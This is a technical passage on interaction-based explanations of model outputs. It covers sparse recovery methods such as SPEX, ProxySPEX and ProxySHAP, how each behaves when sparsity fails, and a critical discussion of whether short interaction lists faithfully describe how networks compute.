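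Masking one feature at a time takes more tests than necessary if every interaction involves only a few features. In 1943, Robert Dorfman pointed out that the US Army could screen soldiers for syphilis by pooling their blood and testing the mixture, since a negative result would clear everyone in the pool. This is called group testing. Masking a block of features works like testing a pool, because an interaction disappears if at least one of its features is in the block. For example, three tests that each mask a different half of eight features are enough to find one feature among them. An interaction of order at most $t$ takes about $t \log n$ such tests, which brings the total to $O(Kt \log n)$ model calls. With 1,000 features and $t = 5$, $t \log_2 n$ is about 50, compared with 1,000 tests of single features.

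The algorithm also has to group interactions differently. If it grouped pairwise interactions among 1,000 features by how they overlap with eight chosen features, about 98% of the pairs would contain none of the eight and fall into the same group. It therefore uses blocks of features instead of single ones, because a low-order interaction is more likely to include at least one feature from a block.

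The guarantees hold with high probability for large $n$, but only if the non-zero interactions are scattered at random. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that real interactions cluster, since two words with a strong joint effect are likely to also appear together in larger interactions. The proof for a noise-tolerant version assumes that all non-zero interactions are equally strong, and that the noise in each group sum is independent and stays the same size no matter how many outputs are summed. This last assumption leaves out the noise amplification that makes Harsanyi interactions hard to measure in practice.

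In tests on three real models with about 20 features each, the algorithm's surrogates were up to twice as faithful as surrogates built from the same number of Shapley or Banzhaf values. The gain was small on multiple-choice reading questions, probably because a single sentence usually contained the answer.

### Choosing each mask from the previous results

The Sparse Möbius Transform fixes all its masks in advance, so the model can process them in parallel. In *Adaptive Sparse Möbius Transforms for Learning Polynomials*, Erginbas, Kang and colleagues (2026) instead choose each mask after seeing the previous outputs. With this approach, the interactions don't have to be randomly scattered.

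The algorithm starts with the sum of all interactions, which is the output for the complete input. Masking a block of features splits this sum into two parts, one from interactions that include none of the masked features and one from interactions that include at least one. The algorithm discards any part that is zero and keeps splitting the others, subtracting interactions it has already found, until each part can come from only one set of features. This takes $O(Kt \log(n/t))$ model calls, or about 3,800 times a constant for $K = 100$ interactions of order up to $t = 5$ among $n = 1{,}000$ features.

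No method could use many fewer model calls than the algorithm of Erginbas and colleagues. They count how many different functions have $K$ interactions of order at most $t$ and compare this with how much information one output can carry. This gives a lower limit on the number of calls, which is smaller than the number their algorithm uses by a factor of only about $\log K$. However, the algorithm has to make its calls one after another. A second version makes them in batches, with about $t^2 \log n$ rounds, but needs about $t$ times as many calls.

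The algorithm can safely discard a group of interactions that sums to zero only if the interactions can't cancel each other out. They do cancel in an OR of two features, a kind of redundancy that is common in language. The interactions that contain feature 1 have values of 1 and −1, which sum to 0. If the algorithm tests feature 1 first, it discards both and returns only the interaction for feature 2, with a value of 1, as if feature 1 had no effect.

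The algorithm also needs exact outputs. Erginbas and colleagues tested it on networks derived from digital circuits and from chemical reactions in cells, where the output is an exact count. For language models, the algorithm is currently more useful as a benchmark for how few calls could be enough than as a practical tool.

### SPEX

Noise is one reason to search for Fourier coefficients instead. Another is that overlapping ANDs are hard to tell apart using random masks. For example, the AND of nine features differs from the AND of the same nine plus a tenth only on inputs that keep the nine and mask the tenth. If each feature is kept with probability one half, this happens once in 1,024 masks. Keeping 90% of the features raises the rate to about once in 26, but the two ANDs then have a correlation of about 0.95, and standard recovery methods work poorly when the correlation is that high.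 Erginbas and colleagues show that no choice of probability avoids this trade-off. Two different parities, by contrast, disagree on half of all masked inputs.

SPEX applies the same steps of grouping, identifying and peeling to parities. It draws eight random masks and combines them in all 256 possible ways, switching a feature whenever an odd number of the chosen masks include it. A small Fourier transform turns the model's 256 outputs into 256 sums, one for each group of coefficients. Two coefficients are in the same group if, for each of the eight masks, the number of features their sets share with the mask is odd for both or even for both.

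To identify a coefficient that is alone in its group, SPEX switches a further set of features in all 256 inputs, masking the kept ones and keeping the masked ones. The coefficient's contribution changes sign if its feature set contains an odd number of the switched features and otherwise stays the same, so each switch gives one bit of information about the feature set.

With seven features, three switches are enough to find a single feature. We can switch {1, 3, 5, 7}, then {2, 3, 6, 7}, then {4, 5, 6, 7}. If the sign changes for the first and third groups but not the second, the feature is number 5. But the pair {1, 4} produces the same pattern, so identifying larger sets takes more switches.

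SPEX identifies the features in an interaction using a method from communications engineering. An error-correcting code adds check bits to a message so that the receiver can work out which bits were damaged in transmission. SPEX treats the features in an interaction as the damaged bits and the sign changes as the check bits. It uses a BCH code, a type once standard in digital communications, with enough check bits to locate up to five damaged bits.

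Noise can flip some of the signs, and each misread sign uses up one of the five errors, so decoding can tolerate three misread signs for a pair and none for an interaction of order 5. SPEX improves on this by also trying other readings of the least certain signs. It then checks that the decoded set belongs in the group and fits the measured sums. If it passes, SPEX subtracts the set's coefficient from the groups in two other designs of 256 inputs each.

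The number of model calls rises slowly with the length of the input, from 21,504 for inputs with 12 to 36 features to 43,008 for inputs with 974 to 1,992 features. The method makes no sense for inputs with 14 or fewer features, because its planned number of calls exceeds the number of possible masked inputs.

The table shows the average R-squared on 10,000 new random masks per input. A small sentiment model scored the film reviews, and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model answered the questions in the other two datasets. The features are sentences from Wikipedia articles in HotpotQA and the words of a paragraph in DROP.

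| Dataset | Features | SPEX | Single features only | Best feasible higher-order fit | Terms found by SPEX |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Film reviews | 8–15 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 1.00 (order 4) | 370 |
| Film reviews | 32–63 | 0.93 | 0.68 | 0.90 (order 2) | 150 |
| Film reviews | 128–255 | 0.82 | 0.63 | – | 114 |
| Film reviews | 1,024–2,047 | 0.71 | 0.59 | – | 82 |
| HotpotQA | 8–15 | 0.87 | 0.38 | 0.84 (order 4) | 108 |
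| HotpotQA | 16–31 | 0.67 | 0.49 | 0.72 (order 3) | 96 |
| HotpotQA | 64–127 | 0.63 | 0.53 | – | 73 |
| DROP | 512–1,023 | 0.55 | 0.48 | – | 36 |

SPEX beats single-feature explanations in every row, but it isn't always better than a full list of interactions where one is feasible. Butler, Kang and colleagues (2026) write in *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs*, a later summary for general readers, that SPEX matches other interaction methods on short inputs and "uniquely retains this performance as the context scales to thousands of features". That is too generous, because on film reviews its R-squared falls from 1.00 to 0.71 as the reviews get longer, and its lead over single-word explanations shrinks from about 0.25 for mid-length reviews to 0.12 for the longest.

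The number of terms in the last column falls from 370 to 82 as the reviews get longer. It seems more likely that SPEX fails to resolve many of the coefficients in long reviews than that the model treats those reviews more simply. If the model did treat them more simply, we would expect the surrogates to stay accurate, but their accuracy falls as well. We therefore shouldn't read 82 as a count of the model's significant interactions.

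### ProxySPEX

Tens of thousands of calls to a large model take a lot of compute. *ProxySPEX* reduces the number by also using a pattern it calls a hierarchy, in which large high-order coefficients tend to come with large lower-order ones. For example, if the coefficient for three words is among the largest, the coefficients for pairs of those words usually are too.

The direct subset rate measures how often removing one feature from an important interaction leaves another important interaction. The important interactions are the feature sets with the $k$ largest Fourier coefficients. Each set's score is the fraction of the sets formed by removing one of its features that are also in the top $k$, and the rate is the average of these scores. For example, if the top four sets are the empty set, {1}, {2} and {1, 3}, the empty set scores 1 by convention, and {1} and {2} score 1 because removing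 their only feature leaves the empty set. {1, 3} scores 1/2 because {1} is in the top four but {3} is not, so the rate is 7/8.

On 20 inputs from a film-review task and an image-captioning task, the rate stayed above 80% for every $k$ tested. Nearly 100% of the sets met a weaker condition, that the set can be built up one feature at a time with every intermediate set also on the list.

This is good evidence that the search can use hierarchy, but the figure may overstate how strongly hierarchy holds. The coefficients came from SPEX surrogates with an R-squared above 0.9, so the test left out inputs that SPEX fits poorly. Single features also score 100% automatically if the empty set is on the list. If they make up half the list, an average of 60% on the larger sets is enough to bring the overall rate to 80%.

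Part of the hierarchy also comes from the Fourier basis. The AND of three features has a single Harsanyi interaction but eight equally large Fourier coefficients, so its direct subset rate would be 100%. A high direct subset rate therefore doesn't show that the model's Harsanyi interactions are hierarchical.

ProxySPEX exploits the hierarchy with gradient-boosted trees, a standard method that adds up the predictions of many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors of the previous ones. It masks the input at random, records the model's outputs and trains the trees to predict those outputs from the masks, so that the trees serve as a proxy for the model. It then calculates the trees' Fourier coefficients exactly, keeps the largest ones and sometimes refits their values to the recorded outputs.

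Trees suit hierarchical functions because they grow one split at a time. For example, with the function $z_1 + z_1z_2 + z_1z_2z_3$, where each $z_i$ is 1 if feature $i$ is kept, splitting on feature 1 immediately improves the prediction, then splitting on feature 2 improves it again, and so on. With a parity of five features, no single split helps until the other four are in place, so nothing guides the choice of the first split. Trees did poorly in simulations where the function had only ten terms, each involving a random set of five features, and no lower-order coefficients.

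On the film reviews and captioned images, ProxySPEX needed about a tenth as many model calls as SPEX to reach the same faithfulness. The speedup was smaller, about threefold for the small sentiment model and fivefold for the larger image model, partly because fitting the trees takes time. Across four datasets, its surrogates were about 15% to 25% more faithful than a penalised fit on single features.

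The tenfold saving may not carry over to much longer inputs. The paper sets its budgets at two to eight times $n\log_2 n$ calls. For 1,000 features, the top of that range is about 80,000 calls, while the standard SPEX design needs 43,008. These budgets are a rule of thumb and don't show how many calls ProxySPEX actually needs, so its advantage on long inputs should be measured separately.

### ProxySHAP

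ProxySHAP, by Thies and colleagues, also fits boosted trees to the masked outputs, but it estimates Shapley or Banzhaf interactions instead of a short list of Fourier coefficients. It differs from ProxySPEX in how it extracts values from the trees and how it handles the trees' errors.

Each leaf of a tree applies when certain features are kept and certain others are masked. Suppose a leaf adds 6 to the output if feature 1 is kept and feature 2 is masked. Its contribution is $6z_1(1-z_2)$, which has a Harsanyi interaction of 6 for feature 1 and −6 for the pair. Splitting the −6 equally gives Shapley values of 3 and −3, and the pair's Shapley interaction is −6. Thies and colleagues derive a formula that gives any leaf's interaction values for every index that is a weighted sum of Harsanyi interactions. Summing these values over all leaves gives the trees' exact interaction values.

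The formula needs one pass through the trees for each interaction, so ProxySHAP can use deep trees. ProxySPEX extracts Fourier coefficients, which can take time proportional to $4^d$ for trees of depth $d$, or about a million steps per tree at depth 10. It may therefore have to cut the calculation short.

The values are exact for the trees but not for the model. Because the indices are linear, the difference is easy to write down. For any set $S$,

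$$\phi_S(v) = \phi_S(\hat v) + \phi_S(v - \hat v),$$

where $\phi_S$ is the chosen index, $v$ is the model's value function and $\hat v$ is the trees' prediction. ProxySHAP can estimate the last term from the trees' errors on the masked inputs it has already run. It multiplies each error by that input's weight in the index, divides by the probability of sampling that input, and averages. If the sample covers all $2^n$ masked inputs, the corrected values are exact.

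The correction usually helps for single features but can make larger interactions worse. For Shapley interactions of order $k \geq 2$, the variance of such an estimate from $m$ samples can be as large as a constant times

$$\frac{n^{k-1}}{m}\,\max_T \big(v(T) - \hat v(T)\big)^2.$$

The variance is this large because the index gives substantial weight to a few masked inputs that random sampling rarely reaches, such as the one that keeps only the features in $S$. Suppose there are 60 features and 10,000 samples, each drawn by first choosing how many features to keep and then which ones. If $S$ has three features, the input that keeps only those three has a weight of 1/58 but a sampling probability of about one in 2 million. If it is drawn, the estimator multiplies the trees' error on it by about 36,000, so even after averaging over the 10,000 samples, this one input moves the estimate by 3.6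 times the error. That multiple is about 0.18 for a pair and 0.006 for a single feature.

On 32 tabular datasets, the correction improved estimates of pairwise interactions as the number of samples grew, but it helped less when there were more features. For higher-order interactions, it sometimes made the estimates worse, even with many samples. Thies and colleagues recommend it mainly for fewer than 30 features, or when the number of samples is much larger than $n^{k-1}$.

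In a comparison with earlier methods on 54 datasets of tables, images, text, graphs and image-text pairs, ProxySHAP had the lowest error both with few model calls, where the best earlier method was ProxySPEX, and with many, where it was a regression method called KernelSHAP-IQ. The error was often smaller by orders of magnitude. On image-text inputs with 60 to 72 features, the uncorrected version of ProxySHAP did best, and the correction made the calculation about ten times slower without improving the explanations.

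Most of these comparisons need the true interaction values, which can be found by evaluating every subset when there are up to 25 features. For larger inputs, the researchers used synthetic functions or models whose structure allows an exact calculation, such as tree ensembles and certain graph networks. Thies and colleagues acknowledge that tree proxies have an advantage when the model is itself a set of trees, but ProxySHAP also did better than the alternatives on different kinds of model. Nobody has the true values for a language model with an input of hundreds of words.

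The correction also makes the results look less sparse. Without it, a set has a non-zero interaction only if all its features appear together on a path through one of the trees. The correction gives nearly every set a non-zero estimate, so counting the non-zero values that ProxySHAP returns reveals little about the model.

### What happens when the function is not sparse

All these methods will return an answer for a function with too many significant interactions, but they fail in different ways.

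| Method | Model calls | Needs, besides sparsity | Result for a function that is far from sparse |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sparse Möbius Transform | order of $Kn$ or $Kt\log n$ | scattered interactions, little noise | few isolated interactions, so a short or empty list |
| Adaptive version | order of $Kt\log(n/t)$ | sums that don't cancel, exact outputs | as many calls as there are interactions to separate, so little or no saving |
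| SPEX | 768 × (1 + about $5\log_2 n$) | mostly low orders | the few coefficients that stand out from their groups |
| ProxySPEX | a few times $n\log_2 n$ | hierarchy | the largest terms of the best trees it could fit |
| ProxySHAP | chosen by the user | trees that fit well | the trees' own interactions, or noisy estimates for every set |

A short list of interactions isn't evidence of sparsity, as SPEX shows. Its three designs sort coefficients into 768 groups in total. Each coefficient it isolates empties at least one group, so it can't separate more than 768 coefficients, even without noise. If a function had a million equally strong coefficients, every group would contain more than a thousand, and SPEX would find few or none of them.

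The main safeguard is to check the surrogate's accuracy on new masks that were not used in the search. In the example with a million coefficients, the surrogate's R-squared on these masks would be close to zero, so its short list would not be an explanation. A high R-squared on new masks rules out a surrogate that has only memorised the outputs it was fitted to.

A middling R-squared can result either from a function that isn't sparse or from a search that missed important terms. For example, if the total variance is 1 and the R-squared is 0.71, the unexplained variance of 0.29 could come from one missed Fourier coefficient of strength 0.54 or from 2,900 coefficients of strength 0.01.

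Random masks also test only a narrow range of inputs. When each of 1,000 words is kept with probability one half, the number kept is almost always between 450 and 550. A surrogate can predict these half-empty texts well and still be wrong about texts with only a few words missing. Random masks also rarely activate high-order ANDs. An AND of 20 features is active on about one random mask in a million, so 10,000 test masks have only about a 1% chance of including one that activates it. The masks used for the search are unlikely to include one either.

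Further checks can narrow down the cause of a low score. Researchers can repeat the search with more model calls. If the R-squared keeps rising and new strong terms appear, the first search was too small. They can also look at the group sums that SPEX leaves unexplained, since a few large leftovers suggest missed coefficients and many small ones suggest a function that isn't sparse. To see whether the search misses strong terms, they can merge a long text into about 15 phrases, test every subset of those phrases, and compare the results with what the search finds. To test predictions close to the original text, they can add masks that remove only a few words and report the error on those separately.

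## Does sparsity justify explaining a model by a few interactions?

The case for explaining a prediction by a short list of interactions has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The interaction values reproduce the model's output on the complete input and on every masked version of it.
2. Only a few of these interactions are significant.
3. The significant interactions are therefore a short and faithful account of the model's inference on that input.

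The first premise holds for any function, so it only establishes what the interaction values mean. The second premise provides the evidence about networks, but it must also require that a surrogate built from the listed interactions alone predicts the outputs accurately. If the surrogate does, the first premise is hardly needed, because a short formula that predicts the outputs well is a good summary of them whether or not a longer, exact formula exists.

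The conclusion follows if "the model's inference" means how the output changes when we mask features, but many researchers want a stronger conclusion. Zhang and colleagues suggest we can regard the interactions as "primitive inference patterns encoded by the ANN" (artificial neural network). In *Revisiting Generalization Power of a DNN in Terms of Symbolic Interactions*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) say more cautiously that we can "roughly" regard them this way.

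Sparsity doesn't show that a model detects the patterns its interactions describe. Suppose one network rates a review by detecting the phrase "never fails", and another stores a separate answer for every masked version of the review. If they give the same output for every masked version, their interactions are identical, although only the first network detects the phrase.

In *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?*, Li and Zhang (2023) acknowledge that an interaction value could be "just a mathematical transformation" that makes the values sum to the model's output. They propose that real patterns should be few, should recur in other inputs of the same category and in other networks trained for the same task, and should consistently push the output towards one category. The formula for interaction values guarantees none of these properties, so a network can fail these tests,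 and Li and Zhang describe extreme cases in which networks did not learn such patterns.

### Do the same interactions recur in other inputs?

Zhang and colleagues computed interactions in a network that detects eyeglasses, using 50 photographs from CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces. They divided each face into the same nine parts, such as the nose and the left eye, and listed the 100 interactions that were most often significant. On average, this list included 83.0% of a photograph's significant interactions. For 100 motorbikes from ShapeNet, a collection of 3D objects, a similar list included 68.7%.

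Nine parts allow 1,022 AND and OR interactions. If each photograph had 30 significant interactions chosen at random from these, some would recur by chance, and the 100 most frequent would cover about a quarter of the total. For 100 photographs of motorbikes, they would cover about a fifth. The measured coverage is far higher than these chance levels.

However, the low order of the interactions could explain much of the difference. Nine parts have 18 single-feature interactions and 72 pairwise ones, counting AND and OR separately, so a dictionary of 100 interactions could hold all 90. That dictionary would fully cover any photograph whose significant interactions each involve at most two parts, even if every photograph relied on different pairs. Reporting coverage separately for each order would show whether particular patterns recur.

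The coverage figure also does not reflect whether an interaction raises or lowers the output. Li and Zhang found that in PointNet, the interaction between the light, front wheel and middle frame raised the motorbike score in all five examples they show, while the one between the handle, front wheel and front frame usually lowered it. In networks trained on tables of Wi-Fi signals and tic-tac-toe positions, the same interaction also tended to have similar effects on different inputs.

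These tests all use inputs whose features correspond from one input to the next. Every face has a nose and every tic-tac-toe board has a centre square, but the third word of one sentence has no counterpart in another. The evidence from recurrence is therefore weakest for language models, which researchers most want to explain with short lists of interactions.

### Do different models share interactions?

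For language models, researchers can instead give two models the same prompt. Lou and colleagues compared pairs of models this way and found that each pair shared 2 to 22 significant interactions per prediction, counting only those with the same sign in both models. The shared interactions are mostly low-order and have much stronger effects on average than the rest.

Two shared interactions could easily be a coincidence. Ten words have 2,046 possible interactions, so if two models each had 80 significant ones chosen at random, they would share about three, and one or two of those would agree in sign. Twenty-two shared interactions are far more than chance would produce if all interactions were equally likely.

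Lou and colleagues also estimate how much of a prediction comes from the shared interactions. They add up the shared effects and the non-shared effects separately, and compute

$$\kappa = \frac{|\text{shared sum}|}{|\text{shared sum}| + |\text{non-shared sum}|},$$

averaged over prompts. Among the more advanced models in the study, such as Qwen3-8B and LLaMA3-8B, $\kappa$ was between 61% and 77%. Older models such as BERT-large had less in common with the others.

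$\kappa$ can be high even when most of the interaction strength is not shared, because positive and negative effects cancel within each sum. Suppose the shared interactions sum to 3 and all have the same sign, while 60 non-shared interactions each have a strength of 0.2 and a random sign. The non-shared interactions would typically sum to about 1.5 in absolute value, which gives a $\kappa$ of about two thirds. But their total strength, ignoring signs, is 12, four times that of the shared interactions. Masking a few words could disrupt the cancellation and make the non-shared interactions matter much more.

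The extraction method may also increase the overlap. Chen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Defining and Extracting Generalizable Interaction Primitives from DNNs*, fit several models together and mainly penalise each interaction's strongest value across the models. An interaction of strength 1 on the same words in two models adds 1 to this main penalty, while two such interactions on different words add 2. The fit is therefore biased towards descriptions in which the models agree. Lou and colleagues use this method to learn their interaction values. Running it on a trained model paired with an untrained one would show how much agreement the method produces by itself.

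### Are low-order interactions more trustworthy?

Zhang and colleagues compared two image classifiers trained on different data. The share of interaction strength found in both fell from more than 70% at order 1 to 32.75% at order 6. Building on this kind of result, Cheng and colleagues argue that interactions which generalise to new data are mostly low-order, while those that don't are mostly medium-order. When they added features that don't generalise, the new interactions were concentrated at medium orders, as they are when a network overfits.

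This supports trusting low-order interactions more on average, but the percentages exaggerate the difference. Ten image patches allow only ten single-feature effects of each type. If all of them were significant in both networks and the signs were random, about half would agree. If each network instead had ten significant interactions picked at random from the 420 candidates at order 6, only about 1% would be shared with the same sign. The one-third agreement at order 6 is therefore much harder to explain by chance than the 70% at order 1.

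A rule that discards all complex interactions would also discard real ones. Chen and colleagues use the example "It is raining cats and dogs", where the meaning "heavy rain" depends on four words together. A model that processes the idiom correctly should have a fourth-order interaction among those words.

### Sentences that people marked and a wrong answer

Interactions can also be checked against human annotations. HotpotQA questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles, and people have marked the sentences needed for each answer. *SPEX* takes the ten strongest interactions for a question and measures what fraction of the sentences in each were marked. Its interactions scored higher than those of two earlier indices, Faith-Shap and its Banzhaf counterpart, at every number of model runs tested. In one example with 128 sentences, the strongest third-order interaction consisted of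 exactly the three marked sentences. With 341,376 possible triples, this is very unlikely to be luck, although the researchers chose which example to show.

A list of interactions can score fairly well even if it misses relevant sentences. If a question has three marked sentences, a list that omits one of them entirely can still score 0.77, while the maximum is about 0.93. The marks also show what a person needs to answer the question, so a perfectly accurate explanation of a model that used a shortcut could still score badly.

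*SPEX* also includes a question that GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model from 2024, usually gets wrong. The question alters the classic trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley is heading for five people and you can pull a lever to divert it. In the altered version, the trolley is heading away from the people, and pulling the lever might strain your muscles. The model answered "false" 92.1% of the time when asked whether it is true that you should not pull the lever.

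According to single-word scores, the two occurrences of "trolley" contributed most to the model's error. *SPEX* found a negative interaction among four words: both occurrences of "trolley", "pulling" and "lever". The researchers suggest that the model may be overfitted to the original puzzle. The interaction only shows how the output responds to masked words, but this hypothesis is more specific than blaming the word "trolley" alone, and it is easy to test. If the familiar combination causes the error, calling the trolley a "cart" or the lever a "switch" should make the model more accurate.

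In another example, a model describes a picture as a dog playing with a basketball, and the image patches showing the dog and those showing the ball have a positive interaction. The researchers conclude that the model understands the dog to be playing with the ball. But the model might produce the same caption whenever a dog and a ball are both visible. Testing it on a picture of a dog asleep beside a ball would help distinguish these explanations.

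### Does the list show how the network computes?

A list of interactions can't distinguish between networks that compute the same outputs in different ways. The usual reply is that researchers can use the list to decide where to start looking inside the network. This is reasonable, and in the trolley example they could start with the four words.

Zhang and colleagues go further and suggest that interactions may be more fundamental than neurons, because interactions, unlike individual neurons, carry over between models. I don't find this convincing, because interactions depend only on a model's outputs. Accurate models trained for the same task tend to have similar outputs, so we should expect some of their interactions to match, however differently the models compute them. Agreement between models is better evidence that an interaction reflects the task than that a particular network represents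 it as a unit.

We can learn more about the inside of a network by masking its parts instead of its inputs. *ProxySPEX* switched off different sets of attention heads, the components that move information between words, in a Llama language model and measured its accuracy on history questions. It then estimated the interactions between heads and used them to decide which heads to keep. The resulting models were more accurate than models whose heads were chosen by scoring each one separately, and more accurate than the best of 5,000 random choices. Interactions accounted for more of the variation in accuracy in deeper layers, especially interactions between heads in the same layer.

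This experiment changes the network itself, so it is direct evidence that some heads depend on one another, but it doesn't show what those heads compute. It also doesn't show that "never" and "fails" form a unit inside a sentiment model, because the features here are heads rather than words.

### What if another list is equally good?

A different basis can give a different short list, and even ANDs and ORs can describe the same outputs in several exact ways. Chen and colleagues found that this ambiguity matters in a real network when they ran the AND-OR fit twice on the same BERT model and sentence, changing only the starting point. The two fits reached similar total strengths, but their lists of the 100 strongest interactions overlapped by only 21%. If the sentence had ten features, two random lists would overlap by about 10%. Even the five strongest interactions differed, so the disagreement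 wasn't limited to weak terms near the threshold.

Two very different descriptions were about equally sparse here, so choosing the sparsest, though sensible, gives little reason to prefer either. Chen and colleagues therefore conclude that sparsity isn't enough and prefer interactions that several models share. Their joint fit increases agreement between the models but slightly reduces sparsity. Preferring shared interactions is a useful rule for choosing a list, but it doesn't show that the network uses that list, since models could also share the interactions on a different one.

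Zhang and colleagues concede much of this in their discussion. They write that their work "simply projects the oracle inference patterns encoded by an ANN" onto interactions, where "oracle" means the network's true patterns. They add that the explanation is "not fully equivalent to the true function". I think this describes the method correctly, but it is hard to reconcile with calling the interactions the network's primitive patterns, because a projection depends on the space we project onto as well as on the network.

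The weaker conclusion holds despite this objection. If two lists of interactions both predict the model's outputs accurately, their predictions must be roughly the same whichever words we mask. It is therefore safer to describe the effects of masking than to present one list as the way the model reached its output. For example, an explanation could state that removing "never" turns a positive rating into a negative one.

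### Can people read the list?

Fifty terms can be hard to understand, even though they are few compared with a thousand. *Succinct Interaction-Aware Explanations* compares three explanations of one model's prediction that a 55-year-old Covid-19 patient would survive. The patient had diabetes and hypertension, both known risk factors.

A short list of single-feature scores oddly showed hypertension as helping the patient survive. The NSHAP method produced 2,516 interaction values. Among them, age and hypertension together raised the chance of survival by 7.8 percentage points, but age, hypertension, diabetes and race together lowered it by 9 points. A reader has no obvious way to combine these numbers without adding up all the other sets that contain the same features.

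The paper's method, iSHAP, instead divides the features into groups and gives each group one score. For this patient it found six groups. One combined age, diabetes and hypertension and had a positive score. The researchers' explanation is that the patient was relatively young, so the two conditions did less harm than in the mostly older patients in the data. The grouped explanation is much easier to read, but each feature can belong to only one group. If age interacted with diabetes and separately with race, iSHAP would have to put all three together or leave out one of the interactions.

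Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2023) had a similar problem in *Explaining How a Neural Network Play the Go Game*, when they tried to teach people what a Go program had learned. They studied the part of KataGo that estimates which side is winning, and computed interactions among ten stones on each board. They counted an interaction as significant only if it was above 15% of the strongest, rather than the usual 5%, but still typically found 100 to 250 per board, which they considered too many to teach.

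They therefore looked for smaller groups of stones that appeared in many interactions and gave each group a share of the effects of all interactions containing it. Professional players recognised some of the results, such as a stone that wasted a move and reduced White's advantage, but other results confused them. In one position, stones 6, 7 and 8 counted in White's favour, while stones 3, 6 and 7 counted in Black's favour by about the same amount.

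Such a group could reflect new knowledge about Go or the network's reaction to strange boards with stones missing. The players were co-authors of the paper, so their judgements aren't an independent test. A better test would be whether other players improve after studying these groups.

People without technical training may also struggle to understand an explanation made up of interactions. In *EUCA* (2021), a study of how to explain AI to such users, only a few participants could correctly read a coloured chart of the interaction between two features. A list of fifty interactions, some involving five or six features, is considerably harder to read.

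*Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) reports a user study in which 34 people saw a decision tree for disease risk and divided the credit between fever and cough. The most common answer was an equal split, which matches the Shapley values. But the study can't show whether people prefer single-feature scores to interactions, because participants had to give each symptom its own number and had no option to say that the risk came from the combination.

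Other researchers use existing annotations instead of readers. *How does this interaction affect me?* (Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu, 2020) reports that its interaction explanations were significantly more interpretable than those of comparable methods, judged by standard annotation labels. Such labels can show whether an explanation picks out sensible words or objects, but not whether a person understands it. Partly for this reason, *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence through the Lens of Feature Interaction* (2021), a review of the field, calls for more advanced user studies.

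A study could give some people a list of interactions and others a list of single-feature scores, then ask both groups to predict the model's output after certain words are masked. Varying the list length would show when extra terms stop improving the predictions.

People don't always need to read the list, though. A computer can use the surrogate to find which ten words to remove to change the output most, and this search is fast when the list of terms is short. A surrogate with 200 terms is small enough for this. *ProxySPEX* reports that the features it found this way affected the output over 20% more than those chosen by single-feature methods.

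### Does the explanation hold for other inputs?

A list of interactions describes the model's output on one input and its masked versions, for one choice of baseline values. For "Her acting never fails to impress", we can use the list to work out the effect of masking "never", but not the effect of replacing it with "rarely", because that doesn't produce one of the masked versions.

*Succinct Interaction-Aware Explanations* tests how far explanations extend to new inputs. The researchers create each new input by randomly mixing features from two data points, predict the model's output from the explanations of both points, and compare the prediction with the actual output. On a credit dataset, iSHAP's groups reached an R-squared of 0.9, while NSHAP and two single-feature methods reached 0.6 to 0.7.

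NSHAP can describe many more interactions than iSHAP, but this didn't help it predict the mixed inputs. A more detailed explanation of masked inputs is therefore not guaranteed to be accurate on other inputs. Some of the gap could come from how the test handles interactions whose features come from both data points, since neither point's explanation describes that combination.

Recurrence across inputs partly answers this objection. If an interaction has a similar effect in most photographs of motorbikes, we have some reason to expect it in the next one. But the dictionary test checks only which interactions are significant, not whether their values stay the same. To make predictions for a new photograph, we would also need the values.

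### What do interactions add to single-feature scores?

Single-feature scores can be identical for models that behave very differently. For example, three different functions of two features can each output 1 when both features are unmasked and 0 when both are masked.

| Function | Shapley values | Pairwise interaction | Output with one feature masked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both features are needed (AND) | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
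| Either feature is enough (OR) | 0.5 and 0.5 | −1 | 1 |
| Each feature adds half | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

The interaction values show whether removing one feature will remove the whole effect, half of it or none, but the Shapley values don't, because they are the same in every row. This matters for someone who wants to know which evidence a decision depends on. If a loan application is rejected only because two problems occur together, the applicant can fix either one, but if each problem is enough for rejection, the applicant has to fix both.

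The interaction in the OR row is also easy to misread. Its value of −1 means that the second feature adds nothing once the first is present. The two features together don't lower the output, which is 1 with either or both. In a film review, "superb" and "wonderful" could have a negative interaction although both words are praise, so a list that shows the interaction without the two single-word effects would give the wrong impression.

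Single-feature scores are enough for some questions. If a model's features hardly interact, adding interactions to an explanation makes it longer but barely changes it. A simple check is to fit a surrogate without interactions and measure its accuracy on masked inputs. If its R-squared is 0.98, adding pairs and triples can improve the fit only slightly on average, although they may still matter for the complete input.

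A short list of interactions is most likely to mislead when a reader draws conclusions from what it leaves out. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a hiring model uses an applicant's age. If age appears only in interactions that are individually negligible but add up to a sizeable effect, age won't be on the list. The auditor can detect this effect by masking age in the complete input and running the model again. Even if the output doesn't change, the model may still use age, because positive and negative interactions may cancel or another feature, such as years of experience, may carry the same information. The auditor would then have to mask age together with those other features.
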